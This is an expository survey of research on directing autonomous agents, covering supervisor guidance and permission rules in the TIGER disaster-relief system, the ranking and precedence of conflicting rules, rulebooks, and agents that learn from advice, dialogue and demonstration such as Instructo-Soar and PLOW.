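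A strategy preference recommends or discourages a way of doing a task. TIGER's supervisor might want agents to try contacting aid organizations for information before they send vehicles to towns on the west coast. That preference influences which plan an agent uses. A preference can also influence how an agent fills in a variable, for example by reserving helicopters for surveys of sectors that trucks won't be able to reach for over a week. Like a permission requirement, a strategy preference consists of a context and an activity specification, ⟨κ, α⟩, but the interpreter handles a match differently.

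| Guidance | Parts | Effect when the context matches |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requirement | Context and activity specification | The agent asks before any action that fits the specification |
| Consultation requirement | Context and role | The supervisor chooses the value for that role |
| Strategy preference | Context and activity specification | The agent favours plans that fit the specification |

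If an activity specification requires only the feature Abandon, a permission requirement that uses it makes the agent ask before dropping a task. A strategy preference with the same specification would encourage the agent to drop tasks. To discourage this, the supervisor can use the 2001 version's "should-not" marker, which reverses the recommendation. The 2002 definition has no such marker, so the supervisor would list Abandon as a prohibited feature instead.

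### A sentence translated line by line

Myers and Morley give a full translation of the strategy preference "Adopt medical emergency tasks that involve more than 5 people".

| In the sentence | Where it goes | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| (Unstated: the agent is deciding how to respond to a task) | Context: required feature of the current goal | TaskResponse |
| "tasks" | Context: role in the current goal | CurrentTask |
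| "medical emergency" | Context: condition on the role | task-type(CurrentTask) = medical |
| "more than 5 people" | Context: condition on the role | task-number-affected(CurrentTask) > 5 |
| "Adopt" | Response: required feature of the plan | Adopt |

Most of the sentence describes the situation, and only one word describes what the agent should do. In the notation of the definitions, let δ be the description of the goal:

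δ = ⟨{TaskResponse}, ∅, {CurrentTask}, task-type(CurrentTask) = medical ∧ task-number-affected(CurrentTask) > 5⟩

The context puts no condition on the agent's beliefs or other plans, so κ = ⟨∅, {δ}, ∅⟩. The response needs a single feature and no roles, so α = ⟨{Adopt}, ∅, ∅, true⟩. The rule is the pair ⟨κ, α⟩.

Under the translated rule, an agent whose truck is busy can comply by recording the emergency as pending, which is hard to see in the English version. Delay-Response has the feature Adopt as well as Delay, because postponing a task still counts as taking it on. This loophole may surprise a supervisor who was thinking of injured people by the roadside. She can close it by adding Delay to the prohibited features, so that α = ⟨{Adopt}, {Delay}, ∅, true⟩. But Immediate-Response requires an available vehicle, so when the truck is busy, no plan in the table is now both applicable and allowed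 by her rule. The agent then has to break the rule, do nothing or free the truck first. Myers and Morley try to resolve this kind of conflict in their 2002 paper.

### One cycle of the interpreter

Suppose a truck is surveying roads, a task with priority 5, when the coordinator sends its agent a medical emergency involving 12 people. The supervisor has given two pieces of guidance: the original medical rule and the requirement to get permission before abandoning surveys with a priority above 3. The agent has the fuller set of task-management plans from the 2001 paper, which let it abandon, postpone or transfer its current task to make room for a new one.

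1. The interpreter collects new goals and changed beliefs, and finds the emergency.
2. It looks for applicable plans and finds four. The agent can take on the emergency and abandon the survey (Adopt, Abandon), take it on and postpone the survey (Adopt, Postpone), take it on and return the survey to the coordinator (Adopt, Transfer), or ignore it (Ignore).
3. It compares the medical rule with the situation. The task is medical and 12 is more than 5, so the rule applies. The three plans with the feature Adopt fit it, and ignoring the emergency does not.
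4. It orders the three plans by whatever other policies it has. Suppose these put abandoning the survey at the top.
5. It checks this plan against the permission requirements. The plan has the feature Abandon, and the current task is a survey with a priority above 3, so the agent asks the supervisor. She refuses.
6. It takes the next plan, which postpones the survey. No permission requirement covers postponing, so the agent goes ahead without asking, and the truck leaves for the emergency.

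This may not be what the supervisor wanted. If she refused because the road survey was urgent, a postponed survey is not much better than an abandoned one. The procedure has no step in which she gives a reason, so the agent learns only that it may not use this particular plan. She can extend the requirement to plans with the features Postpone and Transfer, but only if she realizes that the agent has these alternatives.

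If the supervisor refuses one plan after another, the process ends when no applicable plans remain. How soon that happens depends on whether the interpreter filters or ranks plans in the third step, and Myers and Morley describe both. A filter removes every plan that violates a rule whose context matches, including the plan to ignore the emergency, while ranking only moves that plan to the bottom of the list. If the supervisor refuses to let the agent abandon, postpone or transfer the survey, a filter leaves the agent with no response to the emergency, while ranking leads the agent to choose the plan that ignores it. The truck continues its survey either way, but with ranking the agent has made a choice that it can record and report.

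In 2001, Myers and Morley treated guidance as a preference and ranked the rules by priority. Their 2002 paper starts by treating guidance as a filter, which they had since defined formally, and then returns to ranking to handle conflicting rules.

### Changing guidance while the agents work

TRAC keeps guidance separate from the plans, so a supervisor can change the guidance during an operation without reprogramming anything. In the first days after the hurricane, she may want agents to get her approval before they abandon a survey. Once emergencies come in faster than she can answer questions, she can withdraw that requirement, and the agents will abandon surveys on their own. Myers and Morley contrast this with earlier models of authority, which were generally static and often followed the structure of an organization.

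Because guidance refers to labels, one rule can also cover many plans, including plans written after the rule. If a developer adds a new plan for responding to emergencies and gives it the feature Adopt, the medical rule will cover it without any change.

Myers also proposed that a planner could use the labels to summarize its own decisions, as in "United was chosen as Carrier for all air transportation". A traveller who reads this summary learns how to object to it, because she would use the same role, Carrier, to forbid United. This was still a proposal in 2000.

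### What the labels cost

Labelling plans adds to the work of writing them. Myers took this objection seriously, because building a planner's knowledge was already slow and expensive, but thought the extra work would be modest. A developer who writes several plans for the same task has to understand how they differ anyway, and a development tool could require a feature for each difference as the plans are written. Myers also expected users who take part in planning to catch some of the gaps in a system's knowledge, so the knowledge could be less complete to begin with. These expectations are reasonable, but *Domain Metatheories* gives no figures for how long labelling takes.

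Myers also argued that mistakes in labels do less harm than mistakes in plans. A small error in a plan can leave a planner unable to find any solution. If a label is missing, the planner may fail to follow a user's advice, but it will still find a solution whenever the problem has one.

This argument is convincing for preferences, which Myers was writing about, but much less so for the permission requirements that TRAC later added. Suppose a developer forgets to put the feature Abandon on one of the plans that drop the current task. The permission requirement never matches that plan, so under the permissive default the agent drops the survey without asking. The supervisor gets no sign that anything is wrong until she notices that the survey is missing. Under a cautious default, the agent would ask about any plan without labels. This would mean more questions, and it still wouldn't catch a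 plan that had the label Adopt and lacked only Abandon.

Labels also limit what a supervisor can talk about. Myers points out that there is no correct metatheory, because different users care about different things. Affordability may matter a great deal to students planning a trip and very little to senior executives. Whoever writes the labels has to anticipate such concerns. TIGER's metatheory for task management had six features (Ignore, Register, Adopt, Abandon, Postpone and Transfer) and two key roles, for the current task and the new one. With these, a supervisor could say a good deal about how an agent should manage competing tasks, but not about how it should carry them out.

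The workshop organizer would face the same limit if her agent worked this way. "No Sunday travel" would be easy to translate if the travel plans had a role for the date, and she could name the college she likes if the booking plans had a role for the venue. But she could ask for "somewhere with a bit of character" only if someone had already recorded which venues have it.

Even with perfect labels, guidance only selects among the plans in the library, so an agent told to prefer ferries can't send a truck across a river by ferry if no plan includes that step.

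The language also can't express guidance for a whole team. "Keep 2 trucks within 15 miles of headquarters" isn't about any one truck, since each may leave as long as enough others stay. An activity specification describes the plans of a single agent, so TIGER couldn't handle this sentence, and Myers and Morley left such guidance to future work. The problem is easy to overlook. They themselves list keeping two helicopters in reserve for evacuations among the strategy preferences for individual agents, then later use the same kind of directive to illustrate what those preferences can't yet express.

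Finally, someone has to write the rules in this notation. Myers and Morley put the interface between person and computer outside the scope of their project, and they present English sentences beside their translations without describing a program that converts one into the other. Myers had written in 2000 that such sentences were easy to map onto the formal structure. That is true for someone who knows the labels, but a supervisor who doesn't know that Adopt includes postponing could write a valid rule and be wrong about what it does.

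### How far TIGER tested the idea

TIGER shows that a computer can apply this kind of guidance. By 2001, its agents handled permission requirements and preferences about managing tasks. The paper also defines consultation requirements, but the description of the working system does not mention them.

The simulation was also simpler than the work it represented. Each agent had at most one active task at a time and could finish it without coordinating with other agents, which Myers and Morley acknowledge made its decisions easier. Survey and emergency tasks had fewer than five subtasks each. With so few combinations, a person can check by hand whether a piece of guidance has the intended effect. That would be much harder with hundreds of plans that affect one another.

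Myers and Morley wrote in 2001 that TIGER, though at an early stage, "already demonstrates the value of directability technology". Neither that paper nor *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* reports an experiment to support this. Both explain the mechanism with worked examples, but don't compare relief operations with and without guidance, or measure how long supervisors take to write rules and how often they get them wrong. The papers therefore don't show whether a supervisor with a good set of rules would have rescued more simulated people, though this is quite possible.

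The labels themselves have some experimental support, though in a different use. In 1999, Myers and a colleague used a metatheory's measures to make a planner produce several plans that differed in ways a person would care about, such as a cheap, uncomfortable trip and an expensive, comfortable one. Myers reported that the method reliably produced such a range in experiments. The planner could work without user input, so the experiments don't show whether people can direct agents well with the same vocabulary.

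## Guidance that conflicts or cannot be followed

A supervisor with a good vocabulary can still write rules that contradict each other or that the agent can't follow when they apply. Either is a serious problem if the interpreter filters out every plan that breaks a rule. Myers and Morley describe two ways such a filter can leave the agent stuck.

Rules can contradict each other. If one rule requires the agent to use plan P and another forbids it, the first removes every plan except P and the second removes P, leaving no plan to use.

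The other problem can arise from a single, sensible rule. In the surveying truck example, an emergency involves 12 people, and the rule is to adopt such emergencies. Suppose the agent can only start a new task at once or ignore it. It cannot start at once because the truck is busy, and the filter removes the plan to ignore the emergency. The agent therefore does nothing, although the supervisor obviously expected somebody to go. Formally it has complied, because the filter only forbids choosing a plan that violates the rule.

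These conflicts come from strategy preferences. Myers and Morley point out that guidance about autonomy can't cause them, because permission and consultation requirements only make the agent ask. If two requirements cover the same action, the agent asks about that action.

### Direct, indirect and situated conflicts

In a direct conflict, rules make incompatible recommendations for the same decision. "Use P" conflicts with "don't use P", and with "use Q" if the agent may respond to each goal only once. Rules can also give a variable different values, as when one puts the staging base at the airfield and another at the harbour. Direct conflicts are easy to detect because the incompatible recommendations appear together when the agent makes the decision.

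In an indirect conflict, the recommended plans look compatible at first but interfere with each other later. The workshop organizer's agent might follow one rule by booking a well-known speaker and another by taking a venue near the station, then discover that the fee and the rent together exceed 20,000 euros. Plans can also wait for each other, or go wrong because one finishes before another. To catch such conflicts in advance, an agent would have to predict how its plans will interact. Myers and Morley considered that an open research problem and did not address indirect conflicts.

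The busy truck creates a situated conflict, in which the agent's current circumstances prevent it from using the plan that the guidance recommends. The same rule would have worked an hour earlier, when the truck was free.

Researchers who wrote policies for managing computer networks had met similar problems. *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002) summarizes a classification of them that coauthors Emil Lupu and Morris Sloman had published in 1999. One policy may forbid an action that another permits or requires, or a policy may require an action that nobody has authorized. In an example from Sloman's lecture *Policy Agents*, a program must back up the staff's computers at one in the morning, but the system forbids everything by default and the administrator forgot to authorize the backup.

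Software can find these potential conflicts before anything runs by checking whether the policies overlap in who acts, on what, and how. It doesn't need to understand what the policies are for. Other conflicts depend on the application. For example, the person who submits an expense report shouldn't also approve it, but the wording of the two permissions doesn't show this, so somebody has to define the conflict before software can find it.

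Early checking is useful because the author can still reword a policy, but it would have done little in the truck example. "Adopt medical emergencies" and "don't drop a survey in progress" are compatible as written and conflict only when an emergency reaches an agent in the middle of a survey. Damianou and colleagues note that finding every such case beforehand would require analysing the system in all its possible states. Myers and Morley instead resolve conflicts while the agent runs.

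### Scoring the plans

They do this by ranking plans instead of filtering them. Each strategy preference has a priority, and a plan *p* gets the score

GRanking(*p*) = Σ GPriority(*q*) over the rules *q* that *p* satisfies − Σ GPriority(*q*) over the rules *q* that *p* violates

Suppose the medical rule has priority 5 and the rule against dropping a survey has priority 3. (Rule priorities are separate from task priorities.) Suppose also, for now, that the agent has some way to free its truck.

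| Plan | Medical rule (5) | Survey rule (3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the survey and go to the emergency | Satisfied | Satisfied | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Drop the survey and go to the emergency | Satisfied | Violated | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Ignore the emergency | Violated | Satisfied | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The agent postpones the survey. If it couldn't postpone the survey, it would drop it, and if it couldn't do that either, it would ignore the emergency, because it can still choose a plan with a negative score when it has no better one. Contradictory rules therefore no longer leave the agent without a plan.

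Each rule is either satisfied or violated, so a plan's score equals the sum of all the priorities minus twice the sum of those it violates, which gives 8, then 8 − 6, then 8 − 10. The highest-scoring plan is therefore the one whose violated rules have the lowest total priority. Rules whose context doesn't match don't affect the choice, because every plan satisfies them trivially and gains the same amount.

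If "use P" and "don't use P" both have priority 4, P and every other plan score 0, so the agent chooses as though the supervisor had written neither rule. The agent can keep working, but the supervisor gets no warning from the method that her rules conflict. Other systems handle such ties in much the same way. In *APIA* (2021), an architecture for agents that reason about policies, one default rule permits the agent to go through a door and another forbids it if the door leads to a private office. Without a stated preference between them, the agent may apply either. Myers (2000), in *Planning with Conflicting Advice*, described a "soft enforcement" method for planners, which favours choices that fit the user's advice but disregards advice that introduces conflicts.

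### Freeing what the plan needs

Ranking alone can't free the busy truck, because if ignoring the emergency is the only applicable plan, it ranks first whatever its score. Myers and Morley therefore also add candidate plans. A developer writes *resolution plans*, which make an unsatisfied precondition true. TIGER has two for freeing a vehicle. One pauses the current task and records it as pending, and the other ends the task and records it as ignored. When the emergency arrives, the agent proceeds as follows.

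1. It finds that the immediate response suits the new task but needs a free vehicle.
2. It looks for resolution plans that produce a free vehicle and can run now. Both qualify, because the truck is working on a task.
3. It joins each of them to the immediate response. The results are two *proactive plans*, which first free the truck and then start on the emergency.
4. It discards any proactive plan that isn't worth the disruption.
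5. It scores the remaining proactive plans alongside the ordinary ones, as in the table.

A proactive plan keeps the features of both its parts, the immediate response and the resolution plan. Both versions have the feature Adopt from the immediate response, but one has DelayCurrent from its resolution plan and the other has DropCurrent, so a rule against dropping surveys can distinguish them. If a developer had instead made "free the vehicle" a subgoal inside the immediate response, the agent would decide how to free the truck only after choosing the response, which is too late to use guidance to compare the options.

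With so few plans, the developer could also write the combined versions by hand. But if ten plans needed a vehicle, that would take 20 combined plans instead of two resolution plans, with more room for error. Plans also cannot bring about some preconditions, such as good flying weather. Myers and Morley consider only resources that tasks can use one after another but not at the same time.

Before interrupting a task, an agent needs to weigh the benefit against what would be lost. Myers and Morley consider the priorities of the old and new tasks and the recovery cost, meaning what is lost by freeing the resource. They describe three ways to weigh these factors. A single function could combine them automatically, but somebody would have to decide in advance how many minutes of lost work equal one point of priority. The supervisor could decide each case, which is flexible but could keep her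 very busy. Or the agent could apply policies to the clear cases and refer the rest to her. For example, a policy might allow an interruption only if the new task has a higher priority and the recovery cost is below 0.5.

They planned to move TIGER to policies of this kind. The version they describe has three fixed conditions instead:

- the current task isn't nearly complete, judged by the time it still needs;
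- the new task has at least as high a priority as the current one;
- at least one strategy preference applies and recommends the proactive plan.

Because of the last condition, an agent never interrupts its work in this way unless the guidance favours it. The first condition can have a worse effect. If the survey needs ten more minutes and the threshold is 15, the agent considers no proactive plan and, with only the two responses assumed here, ignores the 12 people. The supervisor can't prevent this by raising the medical rule's priority to 100, because the first condition rules out the proactive plans before the agent ranks anything. A policy could set a threshold that falls as the new task's priority rises, which would avoid the problem.

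The agent must also clean up after an interruption. In Myers and Morley's example, a truck has already picked up supplies for delivery when its agent ends the task. At a minimum, the truck should take them to a local depot so that another agent can deliver them. This requires *forward recovery*, meaning further actions that lead from a half-finished task to a known, safe state. Some software recovers from failures by restoring a saved earlier state, but that can't reverse the 40 miles a truck has already driven. The agent also needs forward recovery when supervisors change their minds about a running task.

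The right recovery depends on how far the task has got, what else the agent is doing, and the state of the world. If the workshop agent drops a venue before it has sent any invitations, it only has to cancel the booking. A day later, once the invitations are out, it may also have to write to 40 people, some of whom have bought train tickets. In the worst case, every combination needs its own recovery method, so developers usually write these methods for one domain at a time. Myers and Morley wrote TIGER's by hand, which was manageable only because its tasks were simple.

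### Settling conflicts by precedence

Scoring requires a number for every rule. Designers of policy systems have also used precedence rules, which settle a conflict based on the kind of rules involved, how specific they are, or when they were written.

A common choice is to let prohibitions override permissions, on the assumption that preventing an action usually does less harm than allowing it. Sloman illustrates the drawback with a university that bans students from rebooting workstations but lets one student, Smith, reboot those belonging to a project. If prohibitions always prevail, Smith's exemption has no effect, and neither does any other exception to a ban. But Sloman also considers this precedence necessary for revoking rights. For example, an older permission shouldn't let a suspended student back in.

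Letting prohibitions prevail over requirements assumes that not acting is harmless. That assumption suits access to computers better than disaster relief. If a truck could reach a medical emergency only by dropping its survey, "don't drop surveys" would prevail over "adopt medical emergencies", and 12 people who might need help would be left by the roadside.

A system can instead prefer the more specific rule, which gives Smith his exemption. Sloman thought this might be more intuitive in many situations, and it was the only precedence rule his group had implemented at the time. But two rules can overlap without either being more specific. "Use trucks in the west" and "use helicopters for medical tasks" both apply to a medical task in the west, so the system needs another way to choose between them.

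Choosing the more specific rule also ignores the order in which the rules were made. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) uses both specificity and order. A specific ban always overrides a broader rule that leaves the agent free to act or not. When the ban is the broader rule, a later, specific freedom counts as an exception to it, but a later ban overrides an earlier freedom. Smith would lose his exemption if the university banned all student reboots after a break-in. The university would probably want that, but it would surprise an administrator who had merely entered the two rules in the wrong order.

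A system can resolve conflicts by applying several tests in a fixed order. The rule system in LispWorks, a Lisp programming environment, lets developers list tests such as priority, recency, specificity and position in the file. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI systems in companies, compares priority first, then prefers "deny" to "approve" and "approve" to "allow". If there is still a tie, it compares specificity and finally the policy's version. The same policies always give the same answer, and an administrator who knows the order can work it out on paper. At equal priority, the ban on students would defeat Smith's exemption before specificity was compared, so the administrator would have to give the exemption a higher priority.

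Damianou and colleagues warn that a system may behave inconsistently when several people set explicit priorities. A medical team and a survey team, for example, could each give their own rules the highest number, and the numbers would no longer help anyone choose between the rules. Myers and Morley's scores depend on the same kind of number, but their framework has one supervisor, who can at least compare her rules with each other.

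The user can also settle conflicts herself, drawing on knowledge she never wrote down, but there may be too many for her to handle. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, reduce the number with a tool that ignores potential conflicts already settled by precedence and shows the user those that matter. Myers and Morley didn't build interactive resolution but expected a complete system to need it. It can't be the only method, because an agent such as a helicopter may be out of radio contact.

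### When minor rules outweigh a vital one

When two rules conflict, only the order of their priorities matters. With a priority of either 5 or 500, the medical rule would override the survey rule, which has a priority of 3. With more rules, the sizes of the priorities matter too. Suppose the agent can reach the emergency only by dropping its survey, and the supervisor has added two rules of priority 2, one against leaving the assigned sector and one against driving after dark. If the trip would break both, it scores 5 − 3 − 2 − 2 = −2, while ignoring the emergency scores 3 + 2 + 2 − 5 = 2, so the agent continues its survey. This happens even though the supervisor gave each new rule a low priority and nobody decided that three rules of convenience together matter more than 12 people who need a doctor.

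She could raise the medical rule's priority to 100, which works until the lesser rules add up to more than that. If she wants every rule to outweigh all the lesser ones combined, the priorities have to double from one rule to the next: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 20 rules, the top one would need a priority of 524,288. It would be easier to rank the rules in order, without assigning numbers.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) takes this approach for self-driving cars. In a *rulebook*, each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules are ordered by importance. An outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, *x* does better on a more important rule. A car may therefore cross a double line to avoid a collision, and no number of lesser infractions can reverse that choice.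 Measuring the degree of violation also improves on Myers and Morley's scores, in which a rule is either satisfied or violated. If a car must exceed the speed limit, a rule that counts the seconds spent speeding still gives the car a reason to slow down soon.

When rules are strictly ordered, the top rule never gives way, however little is at stake. If the top rule minimizes the risk of an accident and the next favours arriving quickly, a truck would take a three-hour detour to reduce its risk from 0.11% to 0.10%. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) addresses this by giving each rule a threshold. If *q* is the risk of violating a rule and γ the acceptable level, the agent considers only the excess, max(*q* − γ, 0). With γ at 1%, both routes have an excess of zero, so the agent takes the quicker one. Somebody still has to choose γ, but a relief coordinator can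 probably judge whether a 1% risk is acceptable more easily than how many hours of delay a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify.

A rulebook can also give several rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum. The supervisor could put the medical rule on top and weight the rules about surveys, sectors and night driving against each other. She would have to be careful when changing the order later. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is sure to preserve the existing preferences if it ranks below all the others, but may reverse choices she was happy with if it goes anywhere else.

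A strict ranking of rules can also be difficult to compute with. The obvious method is to find the best solution for the top rule, then improve on each lower rule in turn without doing worse on the rules above it. In simulated driving tests in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), a planner that worked this way sometimes reached a poor solution for lane keeping. In two scenarios the car left the road and stopped, and optimizing for the lower rules couldn't correct this. The risk arises when a planner searches a continuous range of steering and acceleration. An agent with only three plans can avoid it by comparing them all.

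Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, add up penalties for broken rules but prohibit some violations outright. Their simulated driver receives one to three penalty points for each traffic rule it breaks, and in an emergency it prioritizes speed over avoiding penalties. On one route, it took 30 units of time and received 15 points in emergency mode, compared with 67 units and no points otherwise. Failing to stop for pedestrians carries three points, the same as exceeding the speed limit by 20 mph, so Tummala and Inclezan added a constraint that excludes any plan that breaks the rules about pedestrians or school buses.

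In one test, the emergency driver stopped for people crossing the road, while a driver from an earlier system without penalties did not. But the emergency driver had approached the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. The constraint did not prevent this because it covered only the rules marked as protecting people. It also rejects any plan that breaks one of those rules, so if every available plan does, the agent again has no plan. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimize harm to people before considering time or other penalties.

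## Teaching agents what people know

Rules and priorities only help an agent choose among actions it already has. Someone must first supply those actions and the facts they depend on, and for decades this was the slowest part of building an agent. Hoping to make it easy, John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker" in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). This program would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, draw conclusions from them, and carry out any instructions it deduced. People could improve its behavior just by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked or what it already knew. McCarthy reasoned that a program can only learn what it can also be told, so he started with telling and left learning from experience for later.

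He also noticed that people instruct computers with a series of commands, but teach each other mostly by describing the situation and adding a few commands about what they want. If the organizer tells her workshop agent that the college kitchen closes on Mondays, a good advice taker could avoid Monday dates, or order sandwiches if only a Monday is free. The command "don't book Mondays" would only make it avoid Mondays. The order of descriptions also matters less, so she can add one later. But a machine can carry out commands faster, and it needs no prior knowledge to follow them. The sentence about the kitchen is useless to an agent that doesn't know guests eat lunch.

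### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a field such as medicine, needed a lot of such background knowledge. Developers called knowledge engineers interviewed or tested experts and looked for compact rules or probabilities that captured what the experts understood. *Learning Linear Causal Models* calls the difficulties of this work the "knowledge bottleneck", citing Edward Feigenbaum's 1977 work. One is that some tasks have no human experts to interview.

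Experts rarely describe their knowledge in the form a program needs. A doctor can say that the system should recommend an effective drug, but the program needs a method made up of steps it can perform. The engineer has to work out that method and may have to invent concepts the doctor never uses. Experts also know things they can't put into words. Each new piece of knowledge therefore had to go through the few people who understood both the field and the program.

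### Turning advice into steps

Mostow tried to automate part of the engineer's job. His *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (1983) deals with advice that refers to information or actions unavailable to the advice-taker. In the card game Hearts, for example, a player shouldn't lead a suit in which an opponent has no cards left, but players can't see their opponents' cards. Operationalization means converting such advice into a procedure that a program can execute.

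Mostow's earlier program, FOO, did this for the advice "avoid taking points". In each round of Hearts, called a trick, every player plays a card and the winner takes all the cards, including any that carry penalty points. *Example Learning System*, a set of course notes from Cardiff University, gives the main steps.

1. A person writes the advice in FOO's notation: (avoid (take-points me) (trick)).
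2. FOO replaces "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions. The goal is now that the player takes no points while everyone plays a card and the winner takes the trick.
3. FOO checks which of these events could give the player points. Playing a card can't, so only taking the trick remains.
4. It compares "the winner takes the cards" with "I take a point card". These are the same event if the player is the winner and one of the cards costs points, so the goal becomes not to win a trick that has points.
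5. The player can't know in advance who will win or what the others will play. FOO therefore replaces "has points" with "may have points", and "don't win" with "play a low card".

The result is a rule that a player can follow with the cards in hand: when following suit in a trick that may contain points, play a low card. It covers less than the original advice, because it doesn't help a player who has no card of the suit. It is also less reliable, because a six may look low but still wins the trick if everyone else plays a three, four or five.

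FOO relied on a person to choose each transformation. Its successor, BAR, searched for them itself, using labels that recorded which facts a player could observe and which events they could control. BAR still needed some human guidance, and a derivation could take over 100 steps. Mostow tested the programs mainly on Hearts, with a few tests in music composition.

BAR could also turn the same advice into very different procedures, depending on which transformations it applied. This is a problem for anyone directing an agent through advice. If the organizer says "don't pester the speakers", the agent might send a reminder every week or none at all, depending on the derivation, and she has agreed to neither. The programs didn't remove the bottleneck either, since somebody still had to define "trick", "avoid" and every other concept the programs used.

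### Instruction in dialogue

An agent can also learn while it works, from a person who explains the next step whenever it gets stuck. In *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, Huffman and Laird (1995) objected that developers had to shut systems down and reprogram them for each new task. Their agent, Instructo-Soar, controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. They built it on Soar, a general agent architecture that turns the solution to each problem into a new rule.

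The hard part of learning from instruction is generalizing from what the instructor said. Suppose the instructor wants an agent to hold an office door open and tells it to pick up a red block and put it by the door. An agent that only memorizes this will look for a red block next time, although any object heavy enough would do. Instructo-Soar finds the conditions that matter by explaining why each instruction worked, as in the following lesson.

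1. The instructor types "Pick up the red block." The agent can move to tables, move its arm, and open and close its hand, but it knows no action called "pick up". It creates a new action with one slot, for the object, and asks what to do.
2. She tells it to move to the yellow table and then to move its arm above the block. The agent doesn't know how to do this with its arm lowered, so it asks again, and she tells it to move up. She then has it move down, close its hand and move up.
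3. She says that the action is finished, and the agent guesses the goal. It assumes that everything that has changed is part of it: the robot is at the table, the hand is holding the block, and both are in the air. The instructor can correct the guess, for example by saying that the robot need not be at the yellow table.
4. The agent recalls each instruction and simulates what follows from it, using its knowledge of what its actions do. If the simulation reaches the goal, the agent keeps the conditions that success depended on and drops the others.

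From "Move to the yellow table", the agent learns that to pick up a small object with an open gripper, it should move to the table the object is on. This rule leaves out the table's color but includes the object's size, which nobody mentioned, because the gripper can hold only small things. The agent can now pick up a green block. Before the fourth step, it could only repeat the original task exactly. It couldn't explain the instructions until then because it didn't know the goal or the remaining steps.

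The robot paused for about 11 seconds when the agent simulated the whole lesson at once. Huffman and Laird also had the agent explain one instruction at a time as it repeated the task, which cut the longest pause to about two seconds. But the agent then needed nine repetitions to learn a nine-step task in general form, or six if the instructor had taught the task as a set of smaller ones.

The explanations depend on what the agent already knows. When Huffman and Laird removed its knowledge of side effects, such as the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it, the simulation no longer ended with the block in the air, so the agent had to guess the conditions from simple heuristics. Unless the instructor corrected it, it learned a rule that applied only to blocks and included those too large to grip. Dialogue reduces the work of adding a new task, but an engineer still has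 to supply the basic knowledge beforehand.

Reasons proved more useful than bare commands, much as McCarthy had expected. When the instructor says "Never grasp green blocks", the agent asks why. If she answers "Trust me", it learns only to avoid green blocks. If she answers that green blocks are explosive, it connects this with what it knows about explosions. If she later mentions that blue blocks are also explosive, it avoids those too.

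The main test was a scenario of 100 instructions, in which the agent demonstrated 17 of its 18 instructional capabilities and learned about 4,700 rules. Huffman and Laird judged that the agent fully or partially met 7 of their 11 requirements for flexible instruction. The scenario shows the range of what the agent could learn, but it is weak evidence of how well other people could teach it, because the agent's designers also wrote the lessons.

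The agent couldn't recover from incorrect knowledge, so an instructor couldn't teach it a rule first and the exceptions later. Once told "Never grasp red blocks", it couldn't learn that red blocks with safety signs were fine. The instructor couldn't interrupt it either. It asked for instruction only when it got stuck, so it would never ask about a method that worked but wasted time.

### Learning from demonstrations

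In programming by demonstration, a person performs a task one or more times and the system works out a general procedure. But any demonstration fits many procedures. Suppose the organizer wants to remove the affiliations from her guest list, and shows the agent by changing "Anna Berg (Oslo)" to "Anna Berg". At least three procedures would give this result, so she needs a second example to tell them apart.

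| Candidate procedure | "Anna Berg (Oslo)" | "Jan de Vries (Leiden)" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first nine characters | Anna Berg | Jan de Vr |
| Keep the first two words | Anna Berg | Jan de |
| Keep everything before the bracket | Anna Berg | Jan de Vries |

One solution is to keep every procedure that fits the examples so far, a set called the *version space*, and discard any that don't fit a new example. The set can be enormous, so the system stores only the most specific and most general candidates, which mark its boundaries. Examples of what to do eliminate candidates that are too narrow, and examples of what not to do eliminate those that are too broad. If all the remaining candidates would edit the next name in the same way, the system can go ahead without determining which is right. Otherwise, it can request another example.

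Tessa Lau, Daniel Weld and colleagues applied this method to text editing in a program called SMARTedit, which could generalize correctly from as few as one or two examples. But editing a name is a small task, and Allen, Chambers and colleagues (2007) point out in *PLOW* that the number of examples needed rises dramatically as tasks become more complex.

The method also fails if the right procedure isn't in the original set, or if a careless demonstration eliminates it. Learning from too few examples can produce rules that are too broad, as happened with the Electric Elves, a group of office assistants. More examples don't always help, because a demonstration shows what a person did but not the condition she checked first. If the organizer sends a reminder to one guest and not to another, the agent has to guess whether she based her choice on the date, the guest's seniority or an unanswered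 email.

### Demonstration with a spoken explanation

People who teach each other usually talk while they demonstrate, and often mention the condition that the demonstration leaves out. Allen and colleagues used this habit in PLOW, which learned web browser tasks from a single demonstration with a running commentary, spoken or typed. PLOW combined the commentary with a record of the user's clicks and text entries, and displayed the procedure it had learned so far in English beside the browser.

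In one example, the user says "Put the name here" and fills in an author's name on a bookseller's search page. PLOW searches the page near that field for a label related to names, finds "Author's name", and learns a rule for finding the field again. The rule can also find other fields by their labels, such as the one for a book's title. In a separate test, after learning to find the "books" tab, PLOW found the other tabs 95% of the time on the Barnes & Noble site and 98% on Amazon.

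The user's wording helps PLOW tell which parts of an example should change and which should stay fixed. If the user says she will show it how to find hotels near "an address", the indefinite article suggests that the address will be different each time. When she later says "the zip code", PLOW takes it to be the zip code of that address. When she says "Put hotels here" and types "hotels", PLOW treats the word as fixed.

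Teaching a loop requires more conversation, so that the user doesn't have to demonstrate the same step for every item. The user highlights the search results and says that they are a list, and PLOW divides it into separate items. She then points out the hotel's name in one item, and PLOW finds the names in all the others and shows them in a new column. If a name is wrong, she can say so and give a second example. To continue over several pages, PLOW asks how many results she wants, and it accepts answers such as "until the distance is greater than 2 miles".

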